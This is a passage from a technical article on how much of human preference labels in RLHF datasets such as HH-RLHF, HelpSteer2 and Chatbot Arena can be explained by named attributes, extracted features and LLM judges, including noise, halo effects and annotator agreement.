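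An attribute that is useless alone can help when combined with others. Refusing is good when someone asks for help with a burglary and bad when they want a recipe, so the two effects may cancel out on average. Oprea and Bâra say their gains come from interactions of this kind. But a model that reads both the prompt and the answer should be able to learn much of this by itself.

Leakage, where information about the test labels reaches a model, is another possible explanation. Go and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model that gave Oprea and Bâra their best result, and noted that its training data included HH-RLHF. If that data included the test pairs, the model's scores are too high. But this can't be the full explanation, because the other nine models improved by similar amounts.

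A model can reach 83% only if two annotators would agree on at least 72% of the pairs, according to the formula for the ceiling. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so nobody can confirm that level of agreement from the dataset alone. It is safer not to rely on the 83% result until someone replicates it. Even if it is right, Oprea and Bâra never fitted a model with the four attributes alone, so their figures don't show how much those attributes explain.

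### Attributes rated by people

In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, three to five human annotators rated both answers in each pair from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer they preferred and how strongly.

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference, so helpfulness alone accounts for about 81% of the variance. No model of HH-RLHF comes close to that, partly because of how Wang and colleagues prepared their labels. For each pair of responses, they kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 81% was therefore measured after they had removed much of the noise and disagreement.

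Helpfulness is also the broadest of the five ratings, and the other four seem to add little to it. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained to predict helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, while one trained on all five ratings scored 92.4.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They may have been judging by a criterion that none of the ratings cover. A simpler explanation is that a five-point scale is coarse. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is slightly better, and a direct comparison brings out the difference.

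Li used these data to study how the ratings combine, fitting decision trees instead of a weighted sum. A decision tree repeatedly splits the pairs by the difference in one rating at a time. The tree for human choices split first on helpfulness, then on correctness and then on coherence. Verbosity played almost no part, and Li concluded that people rely on it very little. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that had judged the same pairs, split first on verbosity, so the method can detect reliance on verbosity.

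The conclusion about people is still too strong. Once a tree has split on helpfulness, verbosity can matter only if it predicts choices among pairs with similar helpfulness ratings. If annotators gave long-winded answers lower helpfulness ratings, the first split would already reflect their dislike of verbosity. Li's result shows that verbosity adds little to an overall rating, but verbosity may still have shaped that rating.

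Guidelines also constrained the annotators' choices. Following the instructions in the prompt came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators had to penalise unnecessary length and pick the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied. An attribute model fitted to such labels therefore partly recovers the guidelines.

### Weights that change with the setting

HelpSteer2's annotators, whose guidelines told them to look facts up online when unsure, put correctness second only to helpfulness. Ordinary users, who have no such guidelines, seem to give correctness less weight. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) used 29 predefined properties to compare the preferences of people and 32 language models on real conversations. It found that people were less sensitive to errors than the models and more inclined to favour answers that supported their own views. A weight for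 correctness therefore applies to a particular group of people doing a particular job.

Weights can also vary within one dataset. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) used several conversational attributes to predict which answer a person would score highest. The weight for reasoning and nuance was 1.04 across all conversations but 0.77 in those where people chose the topic without guidance. A model with a single weight for each attribute averages over such differences, and its errors in each kind of conversation become part of the residual.

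Letting the attributes interact doesn't always improve predictions. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used four features of a situation, such as its urgency and the effort involved, to predict which kind of help people wanted. The models were right about 60% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common choice. Adding all six pairwise interactions barely changed the accuracy (59.5%, against 59.7% without them). Yet in the best of these models, the interactions accounted for 62% of the total importance by a standard measure. People were choosing between kinds of assistance rather than pairs of answers, but the same caution applies generally, because an attribute's importance within a model doesn't show how much less accurate the model would be without it.

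The comparison site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses a fixed list for another purpose. Its visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models chosen at random, and the site turns the votes into a public ranking, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes. Models can gain votes by writing longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena introduced an adjustment called *style control*. It adds length and counts of formatting elements, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley–Terry model:

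P(A preferred) = σ( s_i − s_j + Σ w_k (a_k − b_k) )

Here s_i and s_j are the overall strengths of the two models that wrote answers A and B, and the sum covers only the style attributes. Each model's strength then reflects how well that model would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

The model strengths absorb everything else that makes one model's answers better than another's on average, including qualities no one has named. Style control is therefore useful for ranking models but less useful for explaining votes. It may also overcorrect, because longer answers often contain more useful detail. When the formula attributes the extra votes to length, a model that won them by being informative loses part of its advantage.

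### When one person gives both the ratings and the choice

People who like something tend to rate it highly on everything, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. It may affect HelpSteer2 because the same annotators rated the answers and then chose between them. An annotator who likes an answer's confident tone might give it 4 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, then prefer it. The ratings would predict the annotator's preference even though the model leaves out tone, which was the reason for the choice.

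Ratings of attributes that take effort to judge are probably the most easily biased. *Human feedback is not gold standard* argues that annotators look for shortcuts, so they rely more on superficial properties such as fluency than on factual accuracy, which they would have to check. A correctness rating may therefore mostly measure how correct an answer sounds.

The halo effect can also make the residual look smaller than any description of the answers could make it. In the earlier example of a variance budget, a model whose attributes describe only the answers could explain at most the 30% of the variance that annotators share. But an annotator's own ratings, given minutes before the choice, can also reflect that person's taste and even their mood, so they could explain part of the other 70%. That would be evidence that people are consistent from one minute to the next, but it wouldn't tell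 us what they value.

A fair test would use one annotator's ratings to predict another's choice. HelpSteer2 has several annotators for every pair, which makes this possible. The published correlation of 0.90 instead uses averages over annotators, which still mix each person's ratings with their own choices.

Li's decision trees provide some indirect evidence that the ratings aren't entirely a halo effect. GPT-4o, which had given none of the ratings, judged the same pairs, and the tree for its choices had nearly the same structure as the tree for human choices, with helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. The human ratings must therefore reflect something that influences a separate judge as well. But GPT-4o also learned from human preferences, and its choices may be swayed by the same confident tone.

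LLM judges can also show a halo effect. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 each of their 24 questions separately, but included both full answers every time. Any overall preference for one answer could therefore bias its judgments of relevance, logic and style.

### Attributes that move together

Good answers tend to be more accurate, clearer and more detailed than bad ones, and often longer. When two attributes nearly always favour the same answer, we can't tell from the labels which of them people care about. For example, if informativeness and length matched exactly, weights of 2 and 0 would give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1.

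In real data two attributes don't match exactly, but a strong correlation between them still makes their weights unstable. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance of each weight by 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5, so a researcher would need roughly five times as many labels to estimate the weights as precisely as if the attributes were unrelated. The correlation barely affects the accuracy of the predictions, so a model's explained share can be reliable even when its weights are too unstable to interpret.

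When Go and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a smaller scorer, Flan-T5-XL, the largest weight shifted from helpfulness to whether an answer took account of the context (0.42). The labels were the same, and detail and factuality kept about the same weights. Flan-T5-XL seems to have scored most of what GPT-3.5 counted as helpfulness under a different attribute.

Sharma and colleagues checked for this problem. If two attributes account for the same labels, a higher estimate for one weight should go with a lower estimate for the other. This pattern was noticeable in only one pair, agreement with the user's stated views and agreement with the user's implied views, which they reported as one combined effect. The other weights are therefore probably not arbitrary, although this check can't show whether an attribute measures what its name suggests.

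The same question applies to reward models with named parts, such as ArmoRM, which scores each answer on 19 labelled qualities before combining the scores into one. If the scores for safety and honesty rise and fall together, ordinary preference pairs can't show that each score measures the quality it is named for. To test that, researchers need pairs that differ on one quality and match on the others. They can use HelpSteer2's human ratings to find such pairs, or write new ones.

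### Noise in the scores

LLM judges sometimes give the same answer different scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, rated pairs of answers to 29 tasks from 1 to 10, fifty times each. Only 55.3% of the variance in the scores came from differences between what the judges were rating, while the other 44.7% came from the judges changing their scores when rating the same thing again.

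Noise of this kind makes an attribute look less important than it is. Suppose that an attribute, measured perfectly, would explain 40% of the variance in the labels. If only 55.3% of the variance in its measured values is signal, it will appear to explain

0.553 × 40% ≈ 22%

The missing 18 points go into the residual, so a researcher searching it for an unlisted criterion would be looking at the effect of one already on the list.

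The real loss is probably greater, because an attribute model uses the difference between two scores. Two answers to the same prompt often deserve similar scores. Subtraction cancels what they have in common, but the noise in both scores remains. If ρ is the share of signal in a single score and r is the correlation between the two answers' scores, the share of signal in the difference is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

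With ρ = 0.553 and r = 0.3, this is only 36%, and the attribute appears to explain 14% of the variance instead of 40%. Averaging repeated scores recovers most of the loss:

| Times the judge scores each answer | Apparent share, unrelated scores (r = 0) | Apparent share, r = 0.3 for single scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 34% | 30% |
| 10 | 37% | 34% |
| Perfect measurement | 40% | 40% |

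Yagubyan's figures are a rough guide at best. The judges rated overall quality rather than separate attributes, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both answers were good. Most scores were above 9, which left little room for real differences. The newer judge had a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. With the simpler formula, the attribute would appear to explain 31% of the variance with the newer judge and 23% with GPT-4o-mini.

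Reliability also depends on the attribute. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three open language models each rated the same texts three times. When rating summaries, two of them gave fairly stable scores for coherence and factual consistency but very unstable scores for fluency. An attribute model built on their scores would understate the importance of fluency the most, even if readers cared about all three attributes equally.

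Switching off the random sampling in the judge's output makes it give nearly the same score every time, but doesn't remove the error in that score. When Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on a test of factual consistency, all three judges agreed with people less often than when the researchers took the majority of three ordinary runs. Averaging can't reduce the error when every run gives nearly the same score.

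Noise distorts results most when attributes are also correlated. A program can count words exactly, while a judge's score for informativeness is unreliable. Suppose that people care only about informativeness, that its true value has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and that 55.3% of the variance in the judge's scores is signal. In a linear regression with both attributes on the same scale, length then receives more than half as much weight as informativeness, because it helps predict the part of informativeness that the judge missed. Adding length also raises the explained share from 55% to 64% of what a perfect measure of informativeness would achieve. A researcher could easily mistake this for proof that people reward long answers.

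All these calculations assume that the judge's errors are random, but some are not. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. All seven departed from human judgment in the same direction on length, creativity and bold text. Averaging more runs or adding more judges of the same kind would not remove these errors from the attribute scores.

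## Attributes extracted from the data

A list of attributes written in advance can contain only the criteria that somebody thought of. Several research groups have tried to avoid this limit by deriving the attributes from the preference data. The resulting lists usually read convincingly, so it is easy to forget to check how well they predict new choices, and how much of that prediction depends on the words in the list rather than on the numbers behind them.

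### From two texts to a list of features

Movva and colleagues first compute an embedding of each answer. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,536, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers then subtract one answer's list from the other's. For the Paris pair, the difference would encode that B adds history and a landmark, though nobody could tell this by reading the numbers.

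To make the differences readable, they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each difference d from a few standard ingredients:

d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

The 32 directions v are the same for every pair in a dataset, while the values z, or activations, are specific to each pair. The network sets all but about four activations to zero, on the assumption that two answers usually differ in only a few ways a person would notice. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activations, but here that restriction made the network learn each concept twice, once for pairs where A had more of it and once for pairs where B did. Movva and colleagues therefore allowed both signs. If one direction stands for background detail, the Paris pair gets a negative activation on it, and swapping the answers makes the activation positive.

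Feature extraction does not use the labels. The features describe how the answers differ, which limits what the labels can reveal. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to hold conversations about values. But PRISM collected answers from 21 language models, and those answers differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ in content, such as whether they suggest practical steps or a change of mindset. The explained shares from the two datasets therefore concern largely different attributes.

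Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "provides direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions". A smaller model then tests the description by choosing which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs where the feature is active. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these choices correlate significantly with the activations. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

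With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough for statistical significance, even though the name then accounts for only 3% of the variation in the activations. The average correlation was 0.33, which corresponds to 11%. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because the judge can only answer "A", "B" or "neither", while activations vary by degree, but a name is still not equivalent to its feature.

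Only the last step uses the labels. For each feature j, a logistic regression estimates its effect on the choice while controlling for ℓ, the difference in word count:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β z_j + γ ℓ )

On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists lowers that chance by 48 points, and using prose without an outline or letter template lowers it by 35. Each regression contains only one feature, so overlapping features can both reflect the same effect. The two Community Alignment estimates probably reflect largely the same dislike of prose.

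### How much the features predict

To test prediction, Movva and colleagues put the activations into a single regression. Its mean AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They describe this as 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, and as 84% of the gain from a regression on the full embeddings. Movva and colleagues had given the same figures in their October 2025 preprint, and the version published at ICLR 2026 breaks them down by dataset. The study covers seven datasets, but the averages match the five in this breakdown:

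| Dataset | Reward model (AUC) | Embeddings (AUC) | Features (AUC) | Features' share of the reward model's gain | Missing from embeddings | Lost in features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% | 22% | 9% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% | 19% | 16% |
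| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% | 23% | 10% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the average gains instead gives 0.172 / 0.266, or 65%. The difference doesn't matter here, but it affects estimates of where the signal is lost that rely on the headline figures. If the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain, the embeddings should achieve 67/84, or 80%, of the reward model's gain. By this rough calculation, the embeddings miss a fifth of the reward model's gain and the sparse features lose about another eighth. The figures for the separate datasets put the two losses at 23% and 10%. In both calculations, most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied.

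The spread between datasets is more informative than the average. On Chatbot Arena, only seven of the 22 features with valid names predicted votes, yet the features came within 7% of the reward model's gain. On HH-RLHF, 15 named features predicted the labels, but the explained share was only 30%. Chatbot Arena also has the weakest reward model of the five, so its high share may partly reflect a model that learned little beyond formatting and a few other obvious differences.

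AUC also makes the features look closer to the reward model than explained variance does. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, one for pairs where the annotator chose A and one for pairs where they chose B, the features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to about 9% of the variance in the labels, and the reward model's 0.766 to about 21%. The features therefore explain less than half as much variance as the reward model, and on HH-RLHF only about a tenth as much.

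The gap between the two must consist mainly of things that annotators respond to in common and that the 32 features, or the way the regression combines them, fail to capture. Occasion noise can't account for the gap, because the reward model predicted that part of the labels on pairs it hadn't trained on. Individual taste is also an unlikely explanation, because the reward model wasn't given the annotators' identities, although it could have inferred something about them from the prompts, which many annotators wrote themselves.

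### Where the missing signal might be

The embeddings may still contain the 23% of the gain that is missing from the regression on them. The regression takes a weighted sum of the differences between two answers, so it can't use information that requires a more complicated rule. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) got far more information from the same kind of embeddings, though it predicted the choices of three LLM judges rather than people. With 32 sparse features, the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.66, depending on the judge. It rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 with 32 features extracted from an inner layer of a neural network, which was trained to predict the judges' choices from the embeddings of the prompt and both answers.

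The better features were much harder to name. At most six of the features from the trained network passed a naming test like the one above, compared with 18 of the 32 ordinary sparse features. A network trained on choices may reduce everything to something like "better overall", and a model told to describe a concrete difference between five pairs of answers would have trouble expressing that. The result therefore doesn't have to mean that the judges follow a criterion that can't be put into words.

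The sparse features also ignore the prompt, so background detail gets the same weight whether the user is a curious traveller or someone filling in a quiz. Movva and colleagues tried adding terms that let the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the prompt. On average, the AUC of the embeddings barely improved, from 0.717 to 0.726. It rose more on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model.

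Correctness could also explain some of what the features miss, but the study was not designed to detect it. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness might dominate those choices and embeddings probably don't encode it. The 67% therefore applies to subjective conversations. Some factual questions must remain, since the filter kept doubtful cases, and a reward model could be detecting errors in the answers that the features can't represent.

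Movva and colleagues point out that all the estimated effects are correlations. If stronger language models use more headings, headings will predict votes even if readers don't care about them. This matters more for interpreting the weights than for measuring the residual, because a reward model will learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal.

### The annotators' own explanations

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer. The autoencoder never used these explanations, so they provide an independent check on its features. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 compared the explanation with the pair's four active features and found that at least one matched in 60.4% of cases. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the rate was 33.3%.

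The features are clearly related to what people say about the answers, but the test ignored direction. GPT-5 was told to count a match if the annotator mentioned the same subject as the feature, even if the annotator praised what the feature described as absent. Also, a feature is active when the two answers differ on it, and people naturally mention differences, so an active feature could match more often than a random inactive one even if it had nothing to do with the choice. To show that features explain choices, the researchers would have to check whether the annotator's stated reason favours the same answer as the feature's estimated effect.

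A third of explanations matched even irrelevant features, presumably because some feature names are so broad. About 40% matched none of the four active features, but not all of these mismatches indicate an unnamed criterion. One annotator chose a plot outline for being the most structured, while the strongest feature on that pair was about time management, perhaps because the outline gave a number of minutes for each scene. Structure is easy to name, but the method emphasized a different feature. Other mismatches may come from bad explanations, since people often describe their own reasoning poorly.

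### Principles tested as words

The AUC of 0.672 comes from the activations, so it doesn't measure how well someone could predict the labels from the 32 descriptions alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) directly tests how well written descriptions predict preference labels. Its method reverses Constitutional AI, in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles. It starts with the feedback and tries to find a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce it.

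For each labeled pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply it to the training pairs. It discards principles that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or that predict more labels incorrectly than correctly. An LLM judge then uses the best remaining principles to predict the labels on new pairs.

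Findeis and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with four human annotators each. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. This is only weak evidence about the principles, because GPT-4o's judgments already match most of the annotators' preferences, and it could have produced the same result without using the list.

They also flipped all the labels, so that the judge had to depart from its usual choices to agree with them. On the full dataset, the judge agreed with 61% of the flipped labels when it had the principles and 34% when it didn't. This experiment is more useful because the 61% must come from the written principles. But reversing all the unaided judge's choices would have scored 66%. The principles therefore gained 11 points over guessing, about 70% of the 16 points available from reversing the judge's own unstated standard for a good answer.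 An earlier run with only 65 training pairs gives almost the same share, 16 points out of 23.

Part of the missing 30% may come from the judge. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the flipped labels, even with principles that GPT-4o had written and could use. A weaker judge seems unable to follow instructions that contradict its usual preferences, and GPT-4o may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. Findeis and colleagues call their lists a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, so a different list might reproduce the labels equally well.

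Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten attributes per dataset. With response length held constant, 43 of the 50 sparse features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering directly and with specifics, and none of those for Chatbot Arena mentioned formatting. But when both sets were included in the same regression, 21 principles and 34 features remained significant. The top sparse features had therefore left out something that a language model could put into words. This may often have been a general impression of quality, which has the same drawback as "informative" and "well written" in the hand-made lists.

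### Reasons supplied after the choice

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) report a much higher figure, with 21 categories capturing more than 89% of preference variation. They gave GPT-4o 18,319 conversations from Chatbot Arena, told it which answer the person had preferred, and asked for the likely reasons. They grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations. The most common were clarity (48% of conversations), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

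The 89% is the proportion of GPT-4o's reasons that fall into the 21 categories, so it measures how varied the reasons are. It doesn't measure how much of the annotators' preferences the categories explain, because nobody used them to predict a choice. In the Paris pair, GPT-4o can cite thoroughness if the annotator picks B and conciseness if the annotator picks A. Both reasons fit into the 21 categories, so the coverage could be just as high if every annotator had chosen at random.

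Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain other people's choices. These raters saw the answers, learned which one had won, and picked from a list of reasons. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time, which Vodrahalli and colleagues take to mean that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences. But the raters hadn't made the original choices and, like GPT-4o, they knew which answer had won. The study therefore shows that people and language models agree on what would be a plausible reason, but not how much of the original preferences the categories leave unexplained.

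### Directions without names

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older way to find structure in embeddings. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by humans and some by GPT models. For each pair they took z, the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and treated every resulting direction as a small reward model.

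Some directions were good at particular tasks. With one base model, a single direction picked the more humorous answer in 96% of test pairs, compared with 69% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. This direction was the best of 100 on a small test, so the 96% somewhat overstates its accuracy, but luck alone wouldn't produce a score that high.

It is less clear that the directions represent human preferences. PCA works from the products zzᵀ, averaged over all pairs. Had an annotator made the opposite choice, z would become −z and the product would stay the same. Apart from a step that centres the data, the labels therefore have no influence on which directions PCA finds. It finds ways in which answers differ, as the sparse autoencoder does. (In the main experiments the embeddings came from existing reward models, so human preferences had already shaped them.)

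Luo and colleagues also used five labelled examples to choose weights for 100 directions, fitting one attribute at a time. With the smaller base model, mean accuracy rose from 71% for the conventional reward model to 90%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from reweighting many directions, regardless of what they represented. With a larger base model, the better of two kinds of random direction gave about a third of the improvement.

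Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each direction meant. Others who have tried could name only a few. Movva and colleagues found valid names for about 5 of 32 principal components, compared with about 20 sparse features. Wedgwood and colleagues found them for 4 principal components and 18 sparse features, although the principal components predicted the judges' choices slightly better. Directions without names can carry the same predictive information as features with names, so an unnamed direction is weak evidence for an unnamed criterion.

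### Whether longer lists help

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether adding more attributes shrinks the residual. In its method, GPT-4o compares each text with a few others and proposes features. The method then selects the features that most help another language model predict the texts themselves. Neither step uses the labels. GPT-4 rates new answers on each feature from 1 to 10, and a regression predicts the choice from these ratings. The comparison list is the 14 attributes from Go and colleagues.

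| List | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 extracted features | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 14 extracted features | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 extracted features | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| 14 attributes chosen by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |

Longer feature lists help, but the gains shrink quickly. Going from 5 to 14 features adds 0.2 to 0.4 points per feature, and going from 14 to 50 adds less than 0.1 per feature. On HH-RLHF, even 50 extracted features do worse than 14 chosen ones, which include the broad attribute "helpfulness".

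Many of the 50 features probably overlap, so the last few points may come at least partly from averaging out the noise in GPT-4's ratings rather than from new criteria. Bravansky and colleagues could check this by having GPT-4 rate the 14 features three or four times each and comparing the result with that of the 50. On the Reddit data, the longer list was also worse for picking the best of several answers. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the regression's pick to a random alternative 68.5% of the time with 14 features, but only 55% with 50.

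Movva and colleagues varied the number of sparse features from 16 to 128 and found that longer lists didn't increase AUC. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features tripled the number of distinct, validly named ones from 24 to 72, so the longer list described more ways in which answers differ. The lack of improvement in AUC fits the method, because every sparse feature comes from the same embeddings. A longer list divides the same information more finely, whereas GPT-4 processes the text again for each rating.

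Scoring from the text itself, rather than from a difference between embeddings, seems to matter a great deal on HH-RLHF. The sparse features' AUC of 0.587 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 56% under the bell-curve assumption. Five features rated by GPT-4 reached 63.6%, and the 24 questions in the study by Sharma and colleagues reached 71.3%. The three studies selected their pairs differently, so the exact differences mean little. But much of what the sparse features miss on this dataset can apparently be described in ordinary words, provided that the scorer works from the text.

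In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), LLM judges compare items in pairs and a statistical model pools their reasons. This more recent method also produced a short list, with fewer and less redundant features than established methods, and it matched their accuracy.

### Different weights for different subjects

Instead of lengthening the list, a researcher can let the weights vary. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, had a language model propose concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers in eight domains, including travel, food, law and software. Their regression gives each concept a weight in domain d of

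β(d) = b + s(d)

where b is common to all domains and s(d) is the domain's own departure from it. A penalty pushes both parts towards zero, so a domain gets its own weight only if the data support it.

With common weights alone, the model predicted 62.3% of choices. Adding each domain's departures from those weights raised this to 65.5%, so about a fifth of the model's gain over guessing came from knowing the domain. A version that scored each answer separately reached 66%, matching the best LLM judge tested and a language model fine-tuned on the same data. Measured against those two, the explained share would be about 100%, but the comparators were weak. The fine-tuned model had only 2,800 training examples, and two off-the-shelf reward models reached only 58%. Five of the eight domains come from Reddit, where Movva and colleagues' reward model, trained on differently filtered data, reached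 an AUC of 0.833, or roughly 75% accuracy.

Calderon and colleagues then fitted the same concepts to the choices that LLM judges made on the same answers, and accuracy rose to between 78% and 85%. A weighted sum of concepts can therefore predict some preferences well. Either the human labels (which include one domain labelled by GPT-4) must contain more inconsistency and disagreement than the judges' choices, or they must depend on things that language models don't propose as concepts or don't score as people would.

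## What annotators disagree about

Agreement rates show how often two annotators choose different answers in the same pair, but not why they do.

### How often annotators agree

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites two early agreement rates from OpenAI, 76% on summaries and 73% for InstructGPT. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so nobody can calculate its agreement rate, but Shen and colleagues found indirect signs of noise. They flipped some of the labels in four datasets before training reward models. With HH-RLHF and one other dataset, the models' predictions moved towards 50% sooner than with the other two. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are also often very similar, which makes it harder to choose between them.

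Percentages can mislead when one option is much more common than the others, so researchers often report *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, which depends on how often each annotator uses each option. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use remembered preferences, checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But kappa was 0, because anyone who accepted everything without looking would have agreed with the second annotator just as often. The annotators may have judged well, but with almost nothing to reject, the check couldn't show whether they would have noticed a bad pair.

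For preference pairs in random order and without ties, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa simplifies to 2B − 1, where B is the agreement rate. This equals the shared part of the variance budget, so at 73% agreement, annotators share 46% of the variance in their labels.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts per pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428), which is close to the early figures. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law, or about 67% to 75% agreement. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models, but by the formula for the ceiling, a model could predict one expert's choices with up to 83% accuracy.

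These experts all had at least a master's degree, yet they agreed no more often than InstructGPT's annotators had four years earlier. One likely reason is that Lv and colleagues removed flawed reports and kept the two best for each question, so the experts had to choose between reports of similar quality. Agreement rates depend on the pairs being compared as much as on the annotators. On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human agreement approached 80%.

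Many projects also ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. They often report a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts far more than two slight preferences in opposite directions. Nvidia's researchers did this for their HelpSteer datasets, most recently in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the unfiltered labels of HelpSteer2 and of MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for any number of annotators.

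| Dataset | Year | Labels per pair | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | – | – | 76% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | – | – | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | 1 | No midpoint on the scale | Unknown |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 4 | Allowed | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, from separate ratings | 2024 | 3–5 | Equal ratings count as ties | Weighted κ 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, direct choices | 2024 | 3–5 | Not allowed | Weighted κ 0.489 |
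| HelpSteer2, direct choices after filtering | 2024 | 3 most similar | Pairs averaging zero removed | Weighted κ 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | 2025 | 3 most similar | Not allowed | Weighted κ 0.890 |
| Research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 2026 | 3 | Choice required | 71.4%, κ 0.428 |
| Chatbot answers (Casu and colleagues) | 2026 | 5 | Allowed | α 0.47 |

Weighted and unweighted figures aren't comparable, so the table can't be used to rank the datasets. The three HelpSteer2 rows are more informative because they come from the same project. Agreement was lower when Zhang and colleagues inferred each preference from two separate ratings than when annotators compared the answers directly. Part of the gap is probably extra noise from subtracting one rating from another, but the jump to 0.878 has a different cause.

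### How filtering raises agreement

Wang and colleagues raised annotator agreement (kappa) in HelpSteer2 from 0.489 to 0.843 by dropping outlying labels and the most contested pairs. Also removing the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

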